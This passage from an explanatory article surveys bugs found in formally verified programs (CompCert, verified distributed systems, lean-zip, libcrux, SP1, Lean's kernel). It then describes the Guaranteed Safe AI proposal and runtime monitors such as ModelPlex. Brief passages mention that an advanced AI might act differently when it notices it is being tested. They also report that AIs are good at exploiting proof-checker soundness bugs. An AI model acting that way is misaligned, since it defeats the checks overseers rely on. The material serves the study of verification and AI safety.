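Some researchers have searched verified programs for bugs of any kind, rather than starting from known weaknesses in processors or computer arithmetic as the laboratory attacks did. They either ran huge numbers of tests or read the code and its proofs. They usually traced a bug to the lines that caused it, so most of the bugs can be attributed to a false assumption about the world, a false assumption about surrounding software, a wrong specification or a faulty proof tool.

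### Random programs and simulated power cuts

A compiler translates a program from a language people write in, such as C, into a processor's instructions. CompCert is a C compiler with machine-checked proofs that its main stages preserve a program's meaning.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. The C standard leaves the effect of many constructions open, so a program that uses them can give different results under two correct compilers. Csmith avoids 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour so that each of its programs has only one correct result. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the numbers they printed. If one compiler's number differed from the rest, that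 compiler was probably wrong.

In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested had silently mistranslated some valid program. Six of CompCert's bugs were in its front end, which processes the C program before the proved stages begin. One affected a function that tests whether −1 is less than or equal to a value that is always 0 or 1. The function should always return true, but the translated version always returned false. The proof assumed that the front end passed on a faithful version of the program, and these six bugs made that assumption about surrounding software false.

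Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal model of the PowerPC processor. A certain PowerPC instruction stores an offset in 16 bits, so the offset can't be lower than −32,768. The model omitted this limit, and CompCert produced an offset of −44,432. This did little harm because the assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the offset, as the developers had relied on it to do.

The middle stages of a compiler rearrange the program to make it faster. Csmith found bugs there in all the other compilers but none in CompCert, after about six years of processor time. This is strong evidence because Yang and colleagues had tuned Csmith to test exactly these stages heavily. Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, strings or recursion, so the result doesn't cover them. CompCert's main developer responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proofs to some of the code that had contained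 them.

*Finding Crash-Consistency Bugs with Bounded Black-Box Crash Testing* (Mohan, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar bug in FSCQ, a file system with a proof that it recovers correctly after a crash. Programs can ask a file system to put a file safely on the disk before they continue. The researchers simulated a power cut immediately after such a request and checked whether the file was still there. They had studied 26 bugs that users had reported in ordinary Linux file systems, and 24 of those could be triggered with at most three operations, such as creating or renaming a file. It therefore made sense to try short sequences systematically.

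Only the 300 shortest tests, with one main operation each, were run on the verified file system FSCQ. They exposed a case in which it lost data that a program had explicitly asked it to save. The cause was an optimization in the unproved code that connects FSCQ's Haskell code to C code, and the developers patched it. The same tests produced no reported bug in Yxv6, another verified file system, but *Finding Bugs in File Systems* (Kim, Xu and colleagues, 2020) later reported 157 bugs, including three in FSCQ and Yxv6.

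### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

In a distributed system, several servers keep copies of the same data so that the service survives if one of them fails. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are notoriously hard to program. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs about the code itself. They spent more than eight months reading code and specifications. They also ran the systems with a tool that simulated faults by duplicating network packets, cutting disk writes short and making the operating system return errors.

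They found 16 bugs:

| System | Shim layer | Proof tools | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdi | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| IronFleet | 0 | 3 | 1 |

None of the bugs was in the proved protocols, although the team had looked for them there. For comparison, the team read a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing total counts, since the deployed systems have far more features and users, but it is hard to dismiss a difference in the protocols, which are the part the proofs cover.

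A proof of the protocol alone would not have ruled out bugs in the code. Verdi's developers verified a working program that implements Raft, a popular protocol for which a machine-checked proof exists. Most other teams write their Raft code by hand. Lim, writing for Antithesis, which sells a testing platform, reports bugs in every Raft program the company had tested by 2026. In one, HashiCorp's programmers had moved the handling of some incoming messages to a separate thread to save time. This broke Raft's assumption that a server finishes one operation before it starts the next. Servers could then store different data in the same place, which Raft is designed to prevent.

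#### Half a request and a repeated packet

The shim layers of Verdi and Chapar were small, but the proofs depended on them completely. One of Verdi's bugs worked like this, with an invented request:

1. A client sends "PUT city Rotterdam" to a server.
2. The network delivers the request in two pieces, the first of which contains only "PUT ci".
3. The server asks the operating system for incoming data once, receives the first piece and treats it as the whole request.
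4. The decoding code can't interpret half a request and raises an error, and the server crashes.

The fix is to collect the pieces until the request is complete. The 2002 proof about SSH had relied on much the same assumption, that messages arrive whole.

Chapar's proof promises causal consistency, which means that anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause. Its algorithms assume a network that neither loses nor repeats messages. But Chapar's servers send their updates by UDP, a simple internet protocol that may do both. An example close to the one Fonseca and colleagues constructed shows the result:

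1. Alice stores the text "no question", then replaces it with "Lunch?".
2. Bob reads "Lunch?" and stores the answer "Yes".
3. The network delivers Alice's first update to Carol's server again. The server checks only whether it already has everything that the update depends on. This is true of any old update, so it applies "no question" a second time.
4. Carol sees Bob's "Yes" and, where the question should be, "no question".

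If a packet is lost instead, Carol's server never receives the update and holds back every later update that depends on it.

Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency is guaranteed as long as the communication properties in their formal model hold. This is a correct defence of the theorem, but the developers had chosen UDP, which does not guarantee those properties, so the assumption was false in every installation, even under normal conditions. They suggested several repairs, including a different network protocol and acknowledgements for each message.

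One of Verdi's crashes happened inside proved code. A function that lists the entries a lagging server has missed calls itself once for each entry, so it ran out of stack memory when there were more than 500,000. The proof covered the list the function returns but not the memory it uses. In all, nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang, although these systems are meant to keep running. The proofs for Verdi and Chapar were about never giving wrong answers, so crashes and hangs do not contradict them.

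#### Faults in the tools

IronFleet had the least unproved code of the three systems and no shim-layer bugs, but its proof tools had three faults. The first was in NuBuild, a program that ran the verifier on each file and read its report. If the prover crashed, the report listed zero errors and then mentioned the crash, but NuBuild read only the number of errors. It would therefore approve any program when the prover crashed, even one that asserted a falsehood. The second fault was that IronFleet came with a prover packaged with incompatible libraries, which made it crash at once. The third made the verifier report success when a user interrupted it.

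None of these faults was in the code that reasons about proofs. Users can also catch them easily by giving the verifier an obviously incorrect program, on the computer that will do the real verification, and checking whether it rejects the program.

#### The disagreement over IronFleet

If a client gets no reply from a server, it sends the request again. If the server has already added 1 to a counter but its reply was lost, carrying out the repeated request would add 1 again. IronFleet's program detects such repeats and carries out each request exactly once, but its specification does not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the detection, and the altered program still passed verification.

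The developers confirmed the observation but denied that it was a bug. IronFleet guarantees linearizability, which roughly means that the group of servers behaves like a single one. The developers did not take this to include exactly-once behaviour. They said they had known about the gap and that an application can filter out repeats itself. Fonseca and colleagues count it as a bug because programmers generally expect such a library to filter out repeats for them.

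The program was correct and the theorem was true, so the dispute is over what users would think the theorem guarantees. The developers added a comment to the code to clarify this, which suggests that it had been unclear. The changed lines also illustrate a practical way to test a specification, which is to break the program on purpose and see whether the proof fails. The team built a tool that does this automatically. It reproduced the IronFleet finding after between about 18 and 8,000 attempts, depending on the function.

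The tool is part of a larger test kit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. The kit focuses on the interfaces between the proved code and everything else, which are typically only a few hundred lines, and does not test the proved code itself.

#### Why two mistakes are needed

Fonseca and colleagues explain why no bugs were found in the proved protocols by the number of mistakes a bug requires. In ordinary software, one programming mistake is enough. In proved software, a mistake in the code makes the proof fail unless a mistake in the specification or the verifier happens to hide it. No proof checks the code in the shim layer, so one mistake is enough there too. By the same reasoning, searchers should sometimes find a wrong specification alongside correct code, as they did in 2026.

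### A compressor that AI agents wrote and proved

lean-zip is a version of zlib, a very common program for compressing data. Ten AI agents wrote it and proved it correct in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. One of its main theorems says that for any data d smaller than one gigabyte,

$$\mathrm{decompress}(\mathrm{compress}(d)) = d$$

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a search for errors in lean-zip in April 2026, with another AI agent doing the searching. The agent did not know that the code had proofs, because the experimenter had removed all theorems and documentation to keep it from giving up early. It ran 16 fuzzers, programs that generate test inputs by repeatedly altering earlier ones, for about 19 hours. It also wrote 48 hostile files by hand, modelled on known attacks on zlib.

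In 105,823,818 test runs the agent found no memory error in the program itself. It found two bugs elsewhere. The more serious one was in Lean's runtime, the unproved C++ code that every Lean program needs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. A processor with 64-bit numbers starts again from zero at 2<sup>64</sup>, so for the largest possible n it calculates

$$(2^{64} - 1) + 24 \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

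The runtime then reserves 23 bytes and starts copying in a file of any length, overwriting whatever follows in memory. A 156-byte ZIP archive with a false size in its header can trigger this. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 up to then, so this false assumption about surrounding software affected all programs written in the language, with or without proofs.

The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archives. This code uses the size given in the header without checking it, so if the header gives a size of several exabytes, the program tries to allocate more memory than any computer has and crashes. No theorems covered the archive reader. In the scheme of four kinds of failure, the bug counts as a failure of surrounding software, but no proof relied on the archive reader, so the bug did not make any proof's assumption false. The page is a small example of how easily people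 misplace the verification boundary, because it first describes the code under test as "purely the verified code" and only later mentions that nobody had proved anything about the archive reader.

It is unclear how much the proofs contributed to the clean result, because the fuzzers looked mainly for memory errors, such as reading beyond the end of an array, and Lean's design excludes many of these from any program. The agent's report credited Lean's type system. A fair test would need a second Lean compressor written without theorems about compression, and nobody has run one. Still, both bugs were outside the proved part, as most of CompCert's had been.

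### The dispute over libcrux

libcrux is a library of cryptographic programs from the company Cryspen, which advertised it as formally verified. In fact only some of its modules have proofs. Early in February 2026 Nadim Kobeissi, whose analysis of TLS 1.3 came up among the protocol attacks, began to publish bugs in libcrux and a related Cryspen library, hpke-rs. The order of events matters, because each side's statements refer to what the other had published by then.

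*On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), published on 5 February by Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, concerned code without proofs. Karthikeyan Bhargavan, a co-founder of Cryspen, replied on 12 February in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He conceded that Cryspen needed to describe its guarantees more precisely, and argued that bugs usually turn up in unproved parts. "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code", he wrote. On the same day, Cryspen published a security notice, GCVE's *GHSA-435g-fcv3-8j26* (2026), which credits Kobeissi with first reporting two of the problems.

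Bhargavan's statement about verified code prompted Kobeissi to look for bugs. Within a week he had published three errors in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM, a key-exchange method meant to resist quantum computers, and one in those for the signature scheme ML-DSA. By June, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi 2026) listed 13 vulnerabilities, nine in unverified code and four in verified specifications and proofs. Bhargavan's statement was consistent with what was publicly known when he made it, but not with the later findings.

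#### Nine bugs outside the proofs

The nine bugs caused the practical damage. One caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. This is apparently the bug Bhargavan took the blame for. He had written a substitute for a special processor instruction, but the substitute never ran in his tests because the modern machines he used always had the instruction. Another bug let a 32-bit message counter return to zero after its highest value. The program would then reuse nonces with the same key, the mistake that KRACK had forced on Wi-Fi devices.

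#### Four errors inside them

The clearest of the four concerns rounding. ML-KEM turns a small number y of d bits back into a number below 3,329 by calculating 3329 × y ÷ 2<sup>d</sup> and rounding to the nearest whole number. A program that can only round down gets the same result if it first adds half the divisor. The specification added 1,664, which is half of 3,329 and belongs to the reverse calculation. For d = 4 and y = 1, the right result and the specification's result are

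$$\left\lfloor \frac{3329 + 8}{16} \right\rfloor = 208 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left\lfloor \frac{3329 + 1664}{16} \right\rfloor = 312$$

The running program had the correct formula, so an attempt to prove that it met this specification should have failed and revealed the error. But Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* ("CE Labs" is Kobeissi's name for Cryspen) reports that the project's settings made the checker accept that part of the proof without examining it. The second error, a missing step in the specification of encryption, went undetected for the same reason, and the program was correct there too.

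The third error was a lemma, an intermediate result in a proof, which stated that 12-bit numbers, which can be as large as 4,095, fit into a single bit. A programmer had evidently copied the lemma from the one-bit case and forgotten to change the 1. The checker skipped slow proofs by default, and no automatic test ever overrode that setting, but the project's status page listed the file as fully verified. An unchecked proof gives no more assurance than a comment, so this error belongs with the faulty proof tools even though the checker itself worked.

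The fourth error was in the model of the environment. To verify fast code for Intel processors, the developers had to describe what each special instruction does and assume, without proof, that the descriptions were correct. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) reports that the description of one multiplication instruction was wrong, so the proofs of code that used it relied on a false assumption about the hardware.

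#### What is left of the disagreement

In the two specification errors, Bhargavan could still say that the verified code had no bug, because the program computed the right thing. But in those cases the code was right because of ordinary tests and careful programmers, not because of the proof. Kobeissi makes his living from security audits and writes about Cryspen with open hostility, partly because it had closed his proposed fixes and blocked his company's account. But the arithmetic is easy to check and supports him.

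Kobeissi also found the same types of failure in a verified cryptographic library from Amazon. In his view, the difference was that Amazon documented the boundary better and had its proofs checked automatically. In a second paper, *Verification Facade* (2026), he criticised the tools that translate Cryspen's code for the prover and described verification that "covers less than it appears to cover".

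Bhargavan describes the longer record of an older library, HACL\*, which he helped build and which Firefox and Linux use. A tool generates 135,000 lines of C and assembly code from the library's 245,000 lines of verified code, and the library also includes 1,800 lines of unproved C. In nine years the developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unproved C, for instance on computers that store the bytes of a number in the opposite order. He gives no exact count and is describing his own project, but his account is more credible because he volunteers the specification errors.

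### A theorem about jumps

SP1 Hypercube, from the company Succinct, lets one computer run a program and give others a short certificate that it ran correctly, so they don't have to rerun it. The programs consist of instructions from RISC-V, an open standard for processors. SP1 describes each step of a run as a row of numbers that must satisfy a set of equations. In October 2025, Succinct and the security firm Nethermind announced Lean proofs for 62 instructions. Each theorem was meant to show that if a row satisfies the equations, the step did what RISC-V requires.

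In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) ran the official RISC-V tests on SP1, which passed 62 of 64. It failed on an instruction it had never supported and on JALR, which makes a program jump to an address in memory. RISC-V defines that address as the sum of two numbers with the last binary digit set to zero. If the numbers are 1,000 and 5, the sum is 1,005 and the program should jump to 1,004.

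SP1 left out the last operation and used 1,005 as the address. Its equations required the address to be a multiple of 4, so it crashed. There was nevertheless a true theorem that SP1 handles JALR correctly under certain conditions. One condition was that the sum, before any digit changes, is a multiple of 4, in which case the missing operation makes no difference. The standard does not guarantee that condition, so the theorem relied on a false assumption about surrounding software, the programs that people would run on SP1. According to a note in the code, a newer version of SP1 would make it possible to prove that the condition is met, but no correct proof could have established this for every program the standard allows.

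The bug made SP1 refuse some valid programs but did not make it certify any false result. Compilers almost never produce such jumps, though an attacker might have used one to stop a service. Gunton considers the bug outside the scope of the proofs, which were meant only to rule out false certificates. Succinct fixed it in its next release.

Gunton's colleague Alex Hicks then had an AI agent list every theorem with its conditions and assess whether they were reasonable. The agent found that a theorem about an instruction called SLTI required the same number to be both 0 and 1. No row can satisfy this, and anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean accepted the theorem even though it proved nothing about the instruction. The agent also found that the theorems about loading two or four bytes from memory compared SP1 with the rule for loading one. The proofs of all the load theorems were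 unfinished anyway. By Gunton's final count, 51 of the 62 instructions had complete and correct proofs.

Somebody corrected the theorem and proved it, which showed that SLTI worked properly. Like the rounding error in libcrux, the mistake was in the formal statement, not in the code. Such a mistake causes no immediate failure, but it removes the proof's protection against errors in later changes to the code.

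### Faults in Lean's kernel

The proofs about lean-zip and SP1 Hypercube depend on Lean's kernel, the part that checks every step, and people found faults there too in July 2026. On 22 July, Lean's developers repaired one that Patrick Hulin had discovered with the help of an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean 2026). Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and the developers had a repair ready an hour after his report. The kernel had failed to check part of a certain kind of definition. Lean's ordinary input stage catches the error, so exploiting the fault requires a program that passes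 the definition directly to the kernel, which an honest mathematician is unlikely to do by accident. A version of the independent checker nanoda that was one week out of date had also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated fault that its developer had just repaired. The quick repair fits Rushby's view that faulty tools are the smallest worry, but he was thinking of honest mistakes. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, expects more such cases because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels", according to Brossard (2026) in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*.

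### What the counts can support

The table sorts 44 findings in proved programs by the four kinds of failure. It omits a few CompCert crashes that Yang and colleagues did not describe, the later bugs in FSCQ and Yxv6, and the faults in Lean's kernel, which is a tool and not a proved program.

| Program | World | Surrounding software | Specification | Proof tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
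| FSCQ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Verdi, Chapar and IronFleet | 0 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| lean-zip | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 1 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| SP1 Hypercube | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 30 | 7 | 4 |

Three quarters of the findings are in the first two columns, which together make up the environment model. The true share is lower, because some of the 30 bugs in surrounding software, like the one in lean-zip's archive reader, were ordinary bugs in code that no proof relied on. Several of the nine bugs in libcrux and hpke-rs were probably of this kind.

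The first column has only three entries, all concerning descriptions of processor instructions. This is mostly because of the programs chosen, which are compilers, file systems and libraries running on ordinary computers. They don't depend on sensors that can drift or pilots who can disobey instructions, and Fonseca and colleagues deliberately left hardware and operating systems out of their search. A similar search in a verified braking system might quickly add many entries, but it would require tests on a track as well as fuzzing.

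The sample of nine programs is also small, and it includes young software, which has more bugs of every kind. The three distributed systems were research prototypes, Cryspen still numbers its libcrux releases below 0.1, and AI agents had only recently written lean-zip. HACL\* is older and widely used, and errors in its unproved code were again more common than errors in its specifications, but that evidence comes from its developers.

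People also search for bugs where they expect to find them. Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on source code and specifications, and say that they may have missed bugs in other trusted parts. Kobeissi looked for where the proofs stopped. Hicks gave his AI agent the JALR bug as an example of what to look for, and it found more bad theorems. Csmith is the best counterexample, since it targeted the stages where CompCert turned out to be sound. The lean-zip experiment also guarded against this bias by hiding the proofs from the agent.

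Finally, the table counts each bug once, however many people it affects. The JALR bug would have affected almost no compiler-generated programs. The faulty substitute instruction in libcrux stopped people's messages from decrypting.

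## How a world model would support a safety guarantee for advanced AI

The developers of lean-zip and of Paris line 14 had to describe only a small part of the world. Some AI researchers want similar guarantees for much more capable systems, which could affect people, markets or the climate. Such guarantees would require describing far more of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a way to provide them. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark.

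Proponents of safety guarantees for advanced AI think that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to show that the systems are safe, as aircraft builders do, and that testing alone cannot show this. If a driverless car covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers may become more aggressive as they get used to such cars. An advanced AI system might also notice that it is in a test and behave differently.

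### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

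Suppose an AI system plans the movements of a warehouse robot that must not hit a wall. The components could work together like this:

1. The AI system proposes a plan for the robot.
2. The world model describes what could happen if the robot followed the plan, including how far it would roll after braking.
3. The safety specification sets a limit, such as a chance of at most one in a million of hitting a wall.
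4. The verifier checks whether there is a proof that the plan stays within the limit. Without one, the plan never reaches the robot.

The AI system itself can remain a black box, because only its output needs a certificate, and AI can help to find the proof. In the simplest case, the certificate establishes that

$$P_M(\text{harm} \mid \text{plan}) \le \delta$$

where M is the world model and δ is the limit. The probability is the one that M assigns, so the certificate is about the real warehouse only if M is right about it.

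In Jackson and Zave's requirements framework, the world model is W. The "safety specification" is closer to the requirement R than to their specification S, because it concerns effects in the world. Proofs about ordinary programs often cover only S and leave R for others to establish. Guaranteed safe AI would formalize R and W too, so a checker could catch mistakes in the reasoning that connects them. The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. By that standard, the model behind the Thule radar was inadequate because it left out the moon.

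Dalrymple and colleagues grade all three components. Specifications range from Level 0 (none), through hand-written rules for a few limited properties at Level 3, to a complete account of everything humans might want at Level 7. Verifiers range from Level 0 to Level 10, with ordinary tests and fuzzers in the lower half. A Level 8 verifier still searches for failures, but has a formula for how much it has not yet covered. A Level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and at Level 10 people can also read and check the proof. Strong guarantees would need a verifier at one of these top three levels.

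### Grades of world model

The scale for world models ranks approaches by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The right-hand column applies each level to the robot's brakes.

| Level | World model | What this could mean for the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are hidden in the training data | The robot has learned to stop on whatever floors it trained on |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network predicts where the robot will stop, but nobody can tell why |
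| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test against models of their own | The generator proposes many models of braking, and engineers check that it gives the textbook one enough weight |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Engineers have checked every equation that links load, floor and braking |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws | A proof derives the limits on braking from mechanics |
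| 5 | None; the guarantee covers every possible world | The program never requests a speed above 2 metres per second, whatever the brakes do |

A Level 5 guarantee holds in every possible world, so no false assumption about the world can undermine it. Few useful guarantees meet that standard. Even "the robot never hits a wall" fails it, because the brakes fail in some possible worlds. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore expect a single system to mix levels, with stronger models for its engineered parts and weaker ones for people and society.

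"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" places hand-built models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5. That seems too high. Engineers wrote the conditions for the Airbus A320's ground lock by hand, but nobody had shown from physical laws that both landing gear legs would compress in time at Warsaw. By the scale's own definitions, such a model would belong no higher than Level 3.

People may not be able to model things like the world economy by hand. One suggestion is to have language models write the world model as a probabilistic program, which is code that includes random events. People could read this code. The main difficulty would be making its predictions accurate enough.

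In AI research, "world model" can also mean a network that learns to predict what its surroundings will do next. Zou (2026), in *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, explains why such a network is not enough for a safety case. The network may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but an engineer needs to know how the risk changes if visibility gets worse during a journey, which is a causal question. Assumptions, limits on uncertainty and safety constraints are often not part of the network either. Most of these models would be at Level 1, where the model contains nothing an auditor can read.

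### Allowing for a wrong model

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that a world model may be wrong. They want the guarantee to weaken as the model becomes less reliable, and they suggest several ways to do this.

The first is to use many models and give each a probability. Suppose the robot hits a wall one time in ten if the floor is oily, and almost never if it is dry. If the engineers put the chance of an oily floor at 1%, the overall chance of a collision is about 0.01 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. Bayesian methods can in principle work out such probabilities from data by considering every candidate theory and giving more weight to those that predicted the data well. The exact calculation is usually too long for any computer. Approximations can get closer to the exact result with more computing time, but they can only give weight to theories that are among the candidates.

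Sometimes nobody can justify a single probability. The engineers may know only that oily floors occur between 0.1% and 5% of the time. They can then keep the whole range and require the guarantee to hold even at the worst value, 5%, which gives a collision probability of 0.05 × 0.1, or one in 200. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, Ammann wants modelling languages that can express it alongside ordinary probabilities.

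People are especially hard to model. An accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an advanced AI system, and probably an unreadable one. Dalrymple and colleagues propose listing what people might do, without saying how likely each action is, and requiring safety in every case. Lygeros and Lynch's model left the behaviour of pilots who ignored their collision advisories similarly open, but their theorem did not cover those pilots. If a model allows people to do anything, it may be impossible to prove that the system is safe.

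A cautious model deliberately allows more kinds of behaviour than can really happen. If tests show that the brakes slow a vehicle by about 2 metres per second every second, the model might allow any rate from 1.5 upwards. A proof that covers all these rates also covers the real brakes, as long as they stay within that range.

The last method is to promise less. A specification can require the system to stay within conditions where the model is known to be accurate, or the guarantee can expire after a fixed time unless somebody renews it. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of time. If the model has a chance of at most ε of going wrong at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps should be safe in reality with a probability of at least

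$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

This formula extends the earlier bound on harm from a model that may be wrong to many steps. If ε is one in 10,000, the probability is 99% for 100 steps but 37% for 10,000 steps. The formula is correct if ε is the chance of an error at each step, given that the model has been right until then. But no proof supplies ε, so someone has to estimate it from experience with the model.

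### From Simplex to ModelPlex

All these methods allow for errors in advance. Dalrymple and colleagues also want to watch for signs of error while the system is running, and to have a trustworthy backup ready, since nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car.

An older design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Seto and colleagues described in 1998. It combines a sophisticated controller that nobody has verified with a simple one that somebody has:

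1. The sophisticated controller proposes a command.
2. A monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe after that command.
3. If so, the command goes ahead. If not, the simple controller takes over.

Rushby's two-channel systems also rely on a simple program to guard a complicated one. But the monitor in step 2 has to predict how the machine will move, so it may approve a fatal command if its model of the brakes is wrong.

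*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) points out that renaming a bouncing-ball file to "car" and proving the model in it safe does not make any car safer. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer designed ModelPlex to check the model against reality. From a model that has been proved safe, ModelPlex derives a test that real measurements must pass.

Suppose, for example, that in the model the warehouse robot travels at 2 metres per second, its brakes reduce its speed by 2 metres per second every second, and its controller makes a new decision every 0.1 seconds. The robot needs 1 metre to stop and covers 0.2 metres between decisions, so the controller may let it keep going only if the wall is at least 1.2 metres away. It can then be proved that a robot that fits this model and follows this rule never hits the wall.

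ModelPlex then turns to a different question, whether the model could have taken the robot from one measured state to the next. A theorem prover simplifies that question until only arithmetic remains. While the robot is braking, the arithmetic is

$$v^+ = v - 2t, \qquad d^+ = d - vt + t^2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 0.1$$

Here v and d are the speed and the distance to the wall at one measurement, v⁺ and d⁺ are the same quantities at the next, and t is the number of seconds between the two measurements. Nobody can prove these equations in advance, because they depend on what the real brakes do. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, explains that filling in the measurements at runtime can complete the proof. If the robot started in a safe state and every pair of measurements has satisfied the equations, the safety theorem also applies to its current state.

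The method can produce three kinds of monitor. A controller monitor checks each command before the machine carries it out, much as in Simplex. A model monitor checks afterwards whether the machine moved as the model allows. A prediction monitor checks whether the command would still be safe one step ahead if the physics differed from the model by some limited amount. That limit is an assumption, and without one no monitor could guarantee anything about the next 0.1 seconds.

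Checking only whether the robot has hit the wall would be much simpler, but it would raise the alarm after the crash.

### A robot with weak brakes

Now the brake pads wear down, and the robot slows by only 1.6 metres per second every second, so it needs 1.25 metres to stop. In the worst case, the controller decides to keep going when the wall is 1.2 metres away and starts braking at 1 metre. Without a monitor, the robot hits the wall at about 0.9 metres per second, even though its controller followed the rule.

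The model monitor can detect the error at the first measurement after braking starts, when the speed should have dropped from 2 to 1.8 metres per second but is 1.84. If the robot's only fallback is the worn brakes, the alarm doesn't help, because the robot is already braking as hard as it can. If it also has an emergency brake that slows it by 4 metres per second every second, it stops with about 38 centimetres to spare.

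Sensor error makes the worn brakes harder to detect. Suppose each speed reading can be wrong by 0.03 metres per second. The difference between two readings can then be off by 0.06, so the monitor has to tolerate a discrepancy of 0.04 and may not raise an alarm. Comparing readings half a second apart would expose the worn brakes, because the discrepancy would have grown to 0.2 while the possible sensor error stayed the same. By then the robot is 20 centimetres from the wall and the emergency brake needs 18, so waiting another tenth of a second would leave too little room to stop.

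A more cautious model would avoid the emergency. If the controller assumes braking of only 1.5, it has to start braking at least 1.33 metres from the wall. The robot with worn brakes then stops 8 centimetres short of the wall without the emergency brake, but every robot with good brakes has to slow down earlier than necessary.

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, used monitors of this kind in a complete chain from a proved model to an executable program. They connected three provers so that compilers and other tools would not introduce new gaps. They say the remaining question is whether the physical environment matches the model, which the monitors check at runtime. They tried the resulting controller and monitors on ordinary commercial robot hardware.

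### Errors that a monitor can miss

A monitor can check only what the sensors measure. The water heater's faulty sensor read 3 degrees low every time, so its readings rose and fell as the model allowed. A monitor that compared successive readings would not have raised an alarm as the water passed 90 °C. Likewise, a program that leaks a key through the processor's cache still computes every value correctly, so a monitor that checks only those values would not detect the leak.

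*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to machines whose sensors only partly reveal their state. Its monitors must allow for every true state that could have produced the readings, so engineers must know how wrong the sensors can be, which the heater's engineers only thought they knew.

The monitor also tests only the parts of the model that the machine is using. The warehouse robot could drive all morning with ruined brakes and pass every check, because the equations for braking don't apply until it brakes. Briefly testing the brakes in the middle of the floor would reveal the fault while there is still room to stop. For the same reason, the monitor can't detect the oil around the corner while the robot is still on a dry floor.

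Measurements may reveal an error in the world model too late to prevent harm. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest screening requests for synthetic DNA with a world model that relates molecular structures to disease. If that model wrongly classified a dangerous sequence as harmless, the first measurement to contradict it might be a sick patient. A fallback controller that could stop a robot couldn't recall a pathogen that had already been released. In applications like this, the world model has to be right before anyone acts on its output, and a monitor adds little protection.

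Finally, a monitor checks whether the world matches the model, but not whether the specification is correct. If the specification forbids hitting walls but doesn't mention people, the robot can run someone over without setting off an alarm.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on this approach since mid-2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives the programme's budget as £59 million, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. Dalrymple was its first director.

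The original plan had three parts. Theorists and programmers would build languages and tools for world models, specifications and proofs. A non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning. Other teams would then test the resulting "gatekeeper", an AI system whose outputs come with guarantees, in settings such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications, according to an earlier version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* reported that nine teams across Britain would work on these applications. ARIA hoped successful demonstrations would help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind such gatekeepers.

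#### Two cancellations

ARIA stopped the machine-learning part in late 2025, shortly before the application deadline. In an interview published by ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he had thought it more likely than not that no team would be selected. Commercial AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive without its help.

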